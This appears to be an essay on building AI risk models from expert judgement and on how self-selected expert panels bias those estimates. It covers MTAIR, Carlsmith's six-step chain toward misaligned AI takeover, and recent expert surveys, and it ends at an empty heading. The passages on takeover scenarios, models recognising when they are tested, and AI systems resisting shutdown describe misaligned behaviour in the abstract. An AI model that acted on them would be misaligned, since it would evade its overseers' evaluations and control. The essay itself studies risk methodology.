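# Community expert input for AI risk models and the biases of self-selected expert panels

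## What AI risk models need from experts

An AI risk model sets out explicitly how developing or using AI could lead to harm, including the causes, conditions and probabilities involved. The approach comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where analysts since the mid-twentieth century have split possible accidents into smaller events, given each event a probability and combined the results. Regulators now want similar models for AI. For example, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define that phrase, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds no consensus on what it should mean.

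An engineer modelling a reactor can look up how often a certain kind of valve has failed, but there is no comparable record of AI systems taking power from humanity. When such data are missing, modellers use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' judgements and their uncertainty as evidence. The panel is the group of people whose judgements the modeller ends up using.

For catastrophic AI risk, much of that judgement has come from a single community of researchers and staff who work on AI safety and AI governance, connected by forums, funders and events. These people know the arguments best, but many of them entered the field because they already believed the risk was serious. Any high estimates they give may therefore reflect who joins the field, what people learn once they look closely, or both, even in the same person. If the estimates reflect what people have learned,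 a modeller who discounts them discards the best information available.

### A model small enough to check

Suppose a modeller wants to know how much damage criminals will do in a year by breaking into hospital networks and locking up the data. A short chain will serve. Criminals make *N* attempts a year. With probability *p*₁ an attempt gets into the network. Given that it does, with probability *p*₂ the intruders reach the important systems before anyone notices. Given that, with probability *p*₃ the hospital cannot restore its data from backups. Each attack that gets all the way through costs *L*. Then

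$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times L$$

Each number that the model needs is a parameter. With invented values of 1,000 attempts, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and a loss of $2 million per completed attack, the model gives ten completed attacks and a loss of $20 million. Suppose a capable AI assistant helps the criminals double their attempts and raises their chance of getting in to 0.15 and of spreading unnoticed to 0.6. The loss then rises to $72 million, although no single change is dramatic.

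Incident records could supply much of the first calculation, but the second requires judgement. A benchmark, meaning a standardised test of an AI system, can show that the system is able to find a certain type of software flaw, but not how many criminals would use it or how hospitals would respond. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others in which historical data set the baseline and experts then estimate how far a given benchmark score should move each parameter. Controlled trials can narrow the gap between benchmark results and real-world use. In an "uplift study", researchers give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a hacking task. Someone must still judge how far results from volunteers apply to criminals.

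### Meanings, links and numbers

The panel has to agree on what counts as getting in before anyone can estimate *p*₁. For example, it has to decide whether a stolen password counts if the thief never uses it. Otherwise, two experts who answer 5% and 30% may agree about hospital security but define "getting in" differently.

Modellers also need experts' help with the structure of the model. A hospital too short of staff to notice an intruder is probably also too short of staff to keep good backups, so perhaps staffing should be a cause of both steps. Some hospitals will pay the ransom at once, a path that the chain leaves out. These choices also determine how many probabilities experts must estimate. In a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows into it, a yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities,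 and one with five needs thirty-two. Few experts will be willing to estimate that many for more than a few events.

Experts can contribute meanings, links or numbers, and someone good at one may be poor at another. An incident responder may know exactly how attackers move through a network but be unable to judge whether their chance of going unnoticed is 20% or 60%. Estimating the probability of a well-described event is a separate skill, measured by calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, have this skill, but they may need someone else to explain the event.

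The AI safety community's expertise is stronger for some parts of a risk model than for others. It coined much of the vocabulary, so it is well placed to define the terms. It shares authority over the causal links with machine-learning researchers, security specialists, economists and others who know some part of the mechanism. Long familiarity with an argument does not by itself show that someone's probability estimates are well calibrated. A panel's bias can enter the model through the definitions, the links or the probabilities, though it is easiest to spot in the probabilities. If panellists can name nine routes to disaster and only two ways to avoid it, their model will have the same imbalance before anyone has estimated a probability.

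### The MTAIR project

One attempt to collect all of these inputs for catastrophic AI risk began with a diagram that the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. It maps the claims that divided people working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. These include whether current machine-learning techniques will scale to general human-level ability and whether a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise or anticipate. The diagram contains no probabilities, but its arrows show which hypotheses favour or disfavour others, and which research approaches and scenarios they support.

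Cottier and Shah's map left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as orthogonality, the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. That makes sense for a map meant to help colleagues argue more productively. It is a problem if the map is used as the basis for a risk model, because outside sceptics may reject the very premises that insiders didn't think worth including. One commenter pointed out that the map also covered accidents but not deliberate misuse, and had no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Cottier and Shah agreed that whether researchers will be careful is a real crux, and said that personal interest had partly determined the map's scope.

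The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend this map and then quantify it. Its members redrew the hypotheses in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. In their version, an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. They planned to fill the nodes with experts' estimates, which users could replace with their own.

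In July 2021 they began publishing the draft as eight posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021), by David Manheim, one of the project's leaders, described feedback from the community as "a form of expert engagement / elicitation" and a critical secondary goal of the series. The forum's comment counts for the eight posts total only 26, with eleven comments under a single post and none under the post about elicitation. The true total is probably higher, because the project also posted on the larger site LessWrong. The commenters were self-selected, since they had to find the forum, read a long technical post and choose to reply.

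Manheim's closing post laid out a more deliberate plan that postponed asking for probabilities. He argued that asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if respondents understand the term differently or doubt that it means anything. He thought the relevant experts for disputes about definitions were probably in the AI safety community and nearby fields, while those for other questions might be machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists.

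Manheim's example of a bad question was whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by another optimisation process. For example, evolution selects for reproduction, but it produced humans, who also pursue pleasure. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, so they would be answering different questions. Manheim also worried that people not already concerned about the issue would be unable to give a useful answer, which would bias the results.

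That worry is about a selection effect that can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a modeller sends the question to a hundred machine-learning researchers, and eighty skip it because they do not know the word "mesa-optimiser". The twenty who answer quite likely learned the word from people who consider mesa-optimisers a danger, so the panel that responds is narrower than the one the modeller invited.

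Manheim and his colleagues Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble adapted pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology, to learn first what experts mean by their terms. Each participant gets a set of cards with terms related to AI or AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms. Participants talk as they sort, and they may add a card for a missing idea or duplicate one that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards are together, how the groups are connected, and whether other people would agree. Each session produces a board of grouped cards and the interviewer's notes, which the team planned to compare between experts to find where their understanding of the subject conflicts.

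Pile sorting lets participants reject the interviewer's categories, which questionnaires seldom do. But the first set of cards still uses the team's own vocabulary, and Manheim acknowledged that the team had not worked out how to present the results except through long qualitative discussion. When he wrote, the team had tried its methods only internally. It does not appear to have published results from sessions with outside experts, and it is unclear whether it ever held any.

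Seven members of the project published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which presents a model built from a literature review and "engagement with experts". By then, the software could accept probability estimates. Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, reports in its case study *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* that Aryeh Englander, one of the seven, later quantified parts of the work with Lumina's Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion.

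When numbers did arrive, they came from somewhere else. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which the project published in 2023, sets the full map aside and uses a chain of six steps from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith:

1. It becomes feasible to build "APS systems", meaning AI systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and awareness of their strategic situation.
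2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems, once deployed, do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
5. The damage grows into a takeover that leaves humanity without power.
6. The takeover destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the chance of catastrophe is the product of all six. Carlsmith's own figures came to about 5%. Moderate differences at each step compound quickly. Someone who puts 0.5 on every step gets 1.6%, while someone who puts 0.8 on each gets 26%.

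The modellers took other people's figures from reviews that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had solicited from AI safety researchers. The reviewers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9.15%, but their estimates varied dramatically. Their probabilities for the first step were spread almost evenly over the whole range, while they agreed that the probability of the last step was close to 1. They might have agreed because the step is obvious or because they share a way of thinking about it, and a modeller cannot tell which from the numbers.

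A few reviewers have no total in the model because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. They objected to the links, and a table of probabilities can't record that objection. The median therefore excludes them and describes only the reviewers who found the framing acceptable.

More problems of this sort emerged when one of the project's contributors took the finished model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship. The fellows thought the trillion-dollar stage fit some takeovers poorly, such as a quiet one in which an AI system gains its resources entirely by legal means. Several wanted to split the third step into one question about whether anyone builds a misaligned system and another about how hard it is to build an aligned one. They also disagreed about terms. Most published forecasts concern "artificial general intelligence", which forecasters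 usually define by performance on tests, so anyone who uses them to estimate when APS systems will arrive risks anchoring on a date for a different kind of system. The fellows raised these points after the probabilities were already in the model, although Manheim had recommended the reverse order in 2021.

He had also wanted the model to include what he called "meta-uncertainties", considerations that a rational decision-maker should weigh but that don't correspond to any particular question in the model. His list included the reliability of long-term forecasting, the reliability of expert elicitation in general and of this team's in particular, possible errors in the model's structure, cognitive biases, and possibilities that nobody had thought of. Someone who doubted long-term forecasting, for instance, would have less confidence in everything the model produced.

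The 2023 model uses the word more technically, mostly for a probability distribution that the modellers fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. The distribution captures how much the reviewers disagree but cannot reveal an error they share, so a panel that agrees for a bad reason will produce a misleadingly narrow curve. As a partial check, the modellers let users weigh the six-step chain against "outside view" considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have failed. The PIBBSS fellows suggested giving the two equal weight, which is another judgement for which no dataset exists.

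### Why modellers fall back on judgement

By 2026, people modelling nearer-term threats were describing similar difficulties. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. They focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with parts of the loss-of-control problem. In their paper, they sort the possible inputs to a risk model into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement, and find serious gaps in the first two.

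Benchmarks, they write, are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and are a poor guide to how likely or how damaging its use would be. Workshop participants added that new AI models soon reach the top score on many tests, that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and that developers report results in formats that can't be compared. Historical records are also flawed, because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, it also gets harder to establish a baseline for attacks without AI, and so harder to tell what AI adds.

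Modellers ask experts how much an AI system helps at some step of an attack when no existing test measures it. Jackson and colleagues therefore call elicitation, in part, "a compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design". They warn that relying on it too much shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement, and they want better evaluations as well as better elicitation. A modeller who accepts this should go through the parameters and mark the ones that a study could measure before recruiting any experts.

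The diagnosis that expert judgement stands in for missing evaluations fits the hospital chain better than it fits Carlsmith's. A well-designed trial could replace a guess about how much AI helps an intruder, but no trial will measure whether humanity's prospects would survive a takeover, so that step has to rely on judgement. Asking experts also doesn't free a modeller from the weakness of the tests. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on. If a panel works from poor benchmarks, its estimates will contain the same faults, and they will be harder to trace.

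Suitable experts are also hard to find. The workshop's participants held that a useful estimate needs someone who knows the domain deeply and understands AI development well enough to see what it changes there. A specialist in hospital security may have little idea what current AI systems can do, and an AI researcher may not know which step of an intrusion usually defeats attackers. Domain experts are already scarce, and the participants thought people with both kinds of knowledge were even rarer. This is plausible, but it is based on practitioners' experience and no one has measured it. Elicitation also takes time, money and an experienced facilitator, which makes substitutes such as superforecasters or language models that simulate experts more appealing. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as working knowledge of AI spreads.

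Until it does, the scarcity of domain experts who also know AI affects the makeup of the panel as well as the budget. A biologist or security engineer who follows AI closely has often made a deliberate effort to do so, and worry about the risk is one obvious motive. The more AI knowledge a modeller demands of domain experts, the larger the share of the panel that may have learned about AI because of that worry.

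### Self-selection, nonresponse and groupthink

Self-selection occurs when people choose to enter a field or join a panel and that choice is related to the opinion the modeller wants to measure. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who were asked but did not. Groupthink occurs when opinions converge because of shared sources, deference or social pressure rather than separate evidence.

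A single panel can suffer from self-selection, nonresponse bias and groupthink. Suppose that, out of a thousand biologists, the fifty who worry most about AI and engineered diseases move into AI safety. This is self-selection, and it happens before a modeller contacts anyone. A modeller then invites all fifty, and only the twenty most alarmed reply, which is nonresponse bias. Those twenty have spent years reading the same few reports and deferring to the same few authors. To the extent that this explains why they agree, their agreement is groupthink.

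These biases need different remedies. Following up with the other thirty until they reply removes the nonresponse bias, but the 950 biologists who never moved are still missing. Anonymous answers relieve social pressure but do not address the effect of shared reading. MTAIR's comment threads were open to anyone and had no list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare those who commented with those who stayed silent.

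Self-selection does not show that an estimate is wrong. The fifty biologists may have moved because they examined the evidence and found it alarming, while their colleagues never looked. The average estimate of all thousand biologists would then be less accurate than that of the fifty. Groupthink is a different problem, because it can make a modeller overconfident even when the shared opinion is correct. If twenty people hold a view because they all read the same argument, the modeller should be about as confident as that one argument warrants.

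## Choosing and recruiting the experts

To tell whether a panel is more worried than the profession it came from, a modeller needs to know who could have been on it. Statisticians call the list or rule that defines this group a sampling frame. For the thousand biologists, the frame could be the membership roll of a learned society, which includes the 950 who never changed field, or the staff pages of a few AI safety institutes, which leave them out.

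A list of names also lets the modeller calculate a response rate, the share of invited people who answer. Modellers can easily read too much into this number. If forty of the fifty people at a safety institute reply, the 80% rate suggests that the answers represent the institute well, but the institute may not represent anyone else. If a modeller emails two thousand conference authors and two hundred reply, the list is broad, but the 10% who replied may not represent it.

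### Six recruiting routes

Modellers usually find experts in one of six ways. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how far they reach beyond people who already follow the AI risk debate.

| Route | Who can enter | Who is missing | Cost | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a forum post | Anyone who reads the forum and cares to reply | People who don't know the forum or dislike arguing in public | Almost nothing | No, because there is no list of invitees |
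| Staff lists of known organisations | Employees of the organisations the modeller thinks of | People who left the field or never joined it | A few days of looking up names | Yes |
| Attendees of an event | People who wanted to go, got a place and could travel | People without the time, money, visa or interest | Low if the organisers help | Only if the organisers share the list of attendees |
| Referral by colleagues (snowball sampling) | People whom existing panellists know | Anyone outside those circles | Moderate, since each new batch of names needs checking | Only if the modeller sends every invitation |
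| Public self-nomination | Anyone who hears of the call and meets the entry rules | People too busy or uninterested to volunteer | Little to advertise, more to screen applicants | No |
| Lists built from publications | Authors in the chosen journals or conferences | Practitioners who don't publish | High, with many addresses to find for few replies | Yes |

Forum comments are at the top, even though anyone may post them, because few people outside the community will see the post. A public form reaches a wider group only if the modeller advertises it more widely. If the link circulates mainly in AI safety newsletters, the applicants will be much the same people who would have commented on a forum post.

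Referral is an efficient way to find specialists, since a hospital security engineer, for example, knows others. But people tend to recommend colleagues whose judgement they trust, and shared views are one reason for that trust. Ten people who agree about AI risk will probably recommend others who agree with them, so a panel can grow from ten to fifty without becoming more varied.

Whom a publication list reaches depends on the search used to build it. A search for papers with "AI risk" in the title will mostly find members of the AI risk community. A list of people who published at a large machine-learning conference will include many who have never written about AI risk, and most of them will ignore an email on the subject. For the middle steps of the hospital chain, the modeller most needs someone like an incident responder who has spent fifteen years removing intruders from hospital networks.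 Neither list will include that person if they have never published anything.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Many panels recruit through several routes, which makes it harder to say whom they represent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through four channels. The MIT-led study used the Delphi method, in which panellists see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and may revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 panellists completed all three.

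For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

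The panel's average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. The five risks with the highest expected severity were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

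These figures are not comparable with the estimates in Carlsmith's chain, because a $100 billion loss is a far lower threshold than the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But they are still high. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A regulator who wanted to act on these estimates would need to know which experts gave them.

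To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included posts at AI research labs, safety or governance organisations, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, and university posts focused on AI governance or risk. Preprints counted as contributions if they had circulated widely and there was evidence that the community had taken them up. Of the 272 people who qualified, 269 met the job requirement and 228 met both requirements.

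A person who thinks the risk is low can pass these tests. An engineer at an AI lab who finds the subject overblown would qualify. But the rules favour people who work on AI risk. A university computer scientist who read the arguments ten years ago, found them weak and went back to working on machine translation would fail both tests. So would most people who could estimate how far an intruder would get inside a hospital network.

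The researchers recruited experts through four channels: direct email to a database of experts they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals; snowball sampling, in which participants nominated colleagues; a public self-nomination form; and outreach through professional networks.

The researchers could track invitations only for the database and the nominations. They invited 826 people through those two channels, and 163 completed the survey, a response rate of 20%. They could not calculate a response rate for the other 109 panellists, 40% of the total, because nobody knows how many people saw the form or a message in a professional network and ignored it. The 20% figure combines strangers whose names came from papers with colleagues whom a participant had personally recommended, and the two groups may have replied at very different rates.

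Comparing the estimates of people recruited through different channels would be an easy way to test whether recruitment mattered. The supplement breaks down the panel by region, type of employer, gender and area of expertise, but not by recruitment channel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 163 tracked panellists had put the chance of some catastrophe at 16% on average and the other 109 had put it at 30%. The panel's average would be 21.6%, which would not reveal the gap. If the two groups had agreed, the public form would be less of a concern, but readers still would not know how the 663 people who were invited but did not finish would have answered. The study's data are public, so anyone could make the comparison if the data include each panellist's channel.

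The published confidence intervals measure only chance variation among people like those on the panel. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers they already had and seeing how much the average changed. This method cannot account for the opinions of people who never joined.

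Panellists chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters varied widely. As many as 163 claimed expertise in AI systems' lack of transparency, but only 84 did for weapons and cyberattacks and 34 for environmental harm. Those 34 raters, an eighth of the panel, put environmental harm among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with safeguards.

It makes sense to have people rate only what they know, but it means they select themselves twice, first when they join the panel and again when they choose their subjects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may be especially concerned about the areas they know best.

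One question, answered by all 272 panellists, offers a partial check. They could pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power second, with 23.5%, so those two results did not depend on a few specialists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth in severity. The two questions measure different things, and the researchers suggest that people may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds or harms that the severity scale missed.

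The panellists came from 37 countries, but of the 211 whose region the researchers report, 79% came from North America or Europe and only two came from Africa. Of the 227 whose type of employer they report, nine worked for a frontier AI company (one of the firms building the most capable systems) and twelve for a government. The panel placed most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. That may well be right, but few panellists would bear that responsibility themselves.

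MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, introduces the panel by its members' affiliations, which include the Korean and British AI safety institutes, Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua. Affiliations are reasonable evidence of competence but little evidence of how worried people were when they agreed to take part.

Saeri and colleagues warn in their paper that experts who nominate themselves for surveys on AI risk may be systematically more concerned than the wider population of experts. The warning applies most obviously to the public form, but an invited expert who gives up several hours to rate AI risks has also, in a sense, volunteered. The researchers preferred domain specialists to generalist forecasters because they thought forecasters lacked the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They also report that the panel's estimates agreed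 with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is only slightly reassuring, because estimates of 2% and 20% would also agree to within an order of magnitude.

Before combining this study with others, a modeller should check whether the panels share members. Many of the panellists also co-wrote the paper, and its author list includes David Manheim of MTAIR and the risk modeller Malcolm Murray, but the paper does not identify which authors were panellists. In a field this small, the same people are likely to take part in several exercises, so a modeller who averages two panels may count some of them twice.

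### Two earlier surveys with a list of names

Researchers have also recruited from a fixed list, which makes it clearer who did not answer. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%.

They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios that might have led to it, plus a catch-all for anything else. The scenarios included a single hostile system taking over the world and people using AI as a weapon in a war. This framing removes much of the effect of self-selection, because someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can still agree on which scenario is most likely.

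If some experts joined the field after reading about a hostile superintelligence, they might still favour that scenario over others. However, 69% of the respondents had lowered their probability for it since their first year in the field, which suggests that they had not simply held on to the argument that led them to join. Some may have lowered it only because other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

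The respondents still disagreed, even though they came from a narrow list. The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey was meant to find out what researchers in the community believed and to help them discuss it, so a list of those researchers was the right sampling frame. A modeller who wanted to know what biologists or security engineers think would need a different frame, even if all 135 had replied.

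Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, needed a broader range of knowledge because they were asking which of 27 safety measures would work against four kinds of risk, from cyberattacks on infrastructure to discrimination. They used purposive sampling, which means picking people for their relevance rather than at random. Their list of 303 names included people who had written important papers, people whom colleagues had recommended, and people they knew through professional networks. About 36% specialized in AI safety, and the rest worked on infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

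A list like this depends on the judgment of whoever compiles it. The researchers drew it partly from papers they considered influential, and three of them worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The community also helped shape the questions. Before the main survey, 15 attendees at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group, rated 37 candidate measures. The researchers used those ratings and a workshop to refine the set of measures.

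The great advantage of the design is that Uuk and colleagues knew something about the people who did not reply. Of the 303 people on their list, 76 (25%) replied, and the researchers published the makeup of both groups. Their percentages imply that about 52 people on the list worked in industry and that six of them replied, roughly 12%. Among staff of non-profit organisations, about 30 of 103 replied, or 29%. These rates assume that respondents described their own sector as the researchers had, but the gap is too large for a few disagreements to explain.

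The researchers suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more concerned about AI risk than people in industry, and that a strong response from AI safety experts might over-represent the most worried people. The evidence for the second suggestion is weak, since about 27% of the AI safety specialists replied, against 24% of everyone else. The shortage of industry staff matters more. At least 91% of respondents judged each measure technically feasible, but very few of them were engineers who would have to build the measures, the people best placed to disagree.

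Surveys sent to wider lists tend to have lower response rates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% answered, compared with 20% for the tracked part of the Delphi panel, 25% for a hand-picked list of specialists and 56% for staff at safety organisations. The surveys also differed in length and date, so this is only a rough pattern, but it is what one would expect if people are more likely to answer questions about AI risk when they already care about it.

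A modeller who replaces a staff list with a conference list may therefore replace one bias with another. The change can still be worthwhile, because the modeller has the names of the people who did not reply, and can look up where they work and what they publish, or telephone thirty of them and ask a single question. A modeller who uses a public form can't do this for the people who never saw it.

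### Who counts as an expert

Every method of recruiting experts needs a rule for who is qualified, and a careless rule can predetermine the panel's answer. In a forum discussion of AI risk estimates, one commenter said they mostly listened to people who had shown they could "reason seriously about weird futures". They knew of no such person who put the risk below about 10%, though they later wondered whether the economist Robin Hanson might be one.

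Many people choose whom to read by whether a writer has shown that they can reason about strange futures, which saves time. But a modeller who chose a panel this way would exclude the low estimates before asking any questions. People show this ability mainly by writing about such futures at length, and those who think the risk is small have less reason to do so. The standard is also subjective, since a reader who puts the risk at 50% may not see an argument for 1% as serious reasoning.

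Another participant in the discussion illustrated the first of these points with tax policy. This participant had never shown that they could reason seriously about tax, because they thought the long-term future mattered more. Someone who believed that tax was overwhelmingly important would be wrong to dismiss their opinion for that reason. Similarly, a very capable person who doubts that anyone can influence the distant future will probably spend their career on something else.

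This participant also questioned the commenter's impression that everyone serious was above 10%. They could find three people whose estimates were clearly higher, and about five estimates that were probably or possibly lower. The commenter's 10% floor therefore depended on whom one remembered to include. The estimates covered different periods and outcomes, so they do not show what serious people believed on average.

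Even so, the participant would have paid more attention to specialists in existential risk than to others, and there is a good case for doing so. It is fair to require some familiarity with the arguments, just as nobody would ask a person who had never heard of ransomware how often hospital backups fail. Someone who has not thought about AI takeover may call it likely one week and absurd the next, depending on how the subject comes up, and an average of such answers would be a poor estimate.

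Field's survey suggests that this requirement would exclude many machine-learning researchers. Among other terms, he asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. In his table, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (In his abstract, the share who had heard of it is 21%, which does not fit the table.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

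Those respondents may have been unconcerned because they had never encountered the arguments, in which case their low estimates deserve less weight. Or they may not have read further because what they had heard did not impress them. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true of different people. Unfamiliarity did not make most of the respondents dismissive, since more than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

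To test familiarity, it would be better to ask candidates to explain an argument in their own words, along with the best objection to it, than to quiz them on vocabulary. A researcher may understand why a system would resist being switched off without knowing that the community calls this instrumental convergence. A vocabulary quiz would exclude that researcher and admit someone who had only heard the term on a podcast.

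If a model has a parameter that depends on how AI systems learn, a modeller who tests machine-learning researchers on safety arguments should also test safety researchers on machine learning. Field found that the AI safety researchers in his sample knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. There were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so this may not be true of safety researchers in general.

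Before recruiting anyone, the modeller can test whether a rule assumes its conclusion by listing several real, informed critics who think the risk is low and checking whether they would qualify. If none would, the rule is probably measuring agreement. The Delphi study's condition that a preprint show evidence of community uptake could fail this test, because a community may be slower to circulate papers that argue against its concerns.

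In the 2020 survey, respondents were not supposed to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This threshold is low and doesn't depend on what they concluded. A modeller could instead accept every answer, ask how long each person had spent on the question, and report the results separately for those who had spent an hour, a week or several years. Readers could then see how much the estimate depends on the minimum time required.

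The modeller can also give experts some familiarity with the debate. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rate the same nine statements before and after reading it. A panel could use a longer briefing that includes the strongest objections, so that hospital engineers and biologists who have never followed the debate could take part. An afternoon's reading won't match years of study, and whoever writes the briefing may push the panel towards their own view. The modeller can at least measure how far the briefing moved the panel's estimates by collecting them before and after.

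## How self-selection shifts a panel's estimate

An expert's estimate reaches a risk model only if that expert chose the field, stayed in it, received an invitation, replied and finished the questionnaire. At each step, those who drop out may hold different opinions from those who continue. These losses can raise or lower the panel's average, and their effects multiply.

### From choosing a field to finishing the survey

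People who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing are more likely to enter AI safety, so a panel of AI safety staff will lack many of the low estimates that sceptics would give. Self-selection could have the opposite effect among people who build AI systems, since someone who thinks the technology might kill everyone is less likely to make a career of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, raises the possibility that this effect lowered the estimates in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

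Some people who take an interest later lose it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an essay in which the economist Philip Trammell describes how this can mislead those who remain. Suppose the case for catastrophe has five steps, each person has an 80% chance of accepting each step, and anyone who rejects a step stops reading. Of 1,000 people who start, about 410 reach the fifth step and 328 accept it. So 80% of those who have heard the whole argument believe it, but only about a third of the original 1,000 would believe it if they all heard it to the end. Each sceptic's objection also looks eccentric, because 80% of the people who considered that step accepted it.

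This would happen whether or not the argument was sound. The commenter Raemon replied that critics' arguments can still be informative. Raemon had hesitated to fully accept the case for AI risk, partly for fear of being talked into it by clever people, but became more convinced over four years of reading critics who seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought the strong selection effect made them weak evidence. Judging the objections is better than counting believers. But a critic who left at the first step had little reason to spend years improving an objection, so the published ones may be weaker than the best sceptics could produce.

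Some sceptics leave for poor reasons. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 sceptics in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The interviewer had noticed that some sceptics reasoned well, while others relied on an already refuted objection and had stopped thinking about the subject. A panel of people who stayed in the field would miss both kinds. Worried people also leave. Someone who decides the problem is hopeless may change career, which would lower the average risk estimate among those who remain.

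The modeller's invitations narrow the group further, and the resulting bias depends on the question. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with people in AI safety and ethics about the value of research on human subjects. The researchers recruited from one conference and their own professional networks, and they suspect that people who doubt the value of such research were less likely to volunteer. The same panel might be skewed on research methods but quite representative on another topic.

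Some invited experts object to the survey itself. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs and what would follow. They wrote to the most-cited AI researchers, asking them to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, answered, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

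Refusals like Dreyfus's remove low estimates, but worried people also refuse to give numbers. For example, the reviewers who objected to Carlsmith's six steps are missing from the MTAIR median. Another researcher might fear a catastrophe and still think any percentage would be false precision. If such people would have given high figures, a panel that accepts only numbers will report an average that is too low.

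Self-selection is easiest to check at the finishing stage, because the modeller already has the first-round answers of panellists who left after that round and can compare them with the answers of those who stayed. In the 2025 Delphi study, 58 of the 272 panellists did not complete all three rounds. Someone who rejects the premise of a long questionnaire about catastrophe may give up halfway, but so may a worried specialist with urgent work.

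### A worked example with two groups

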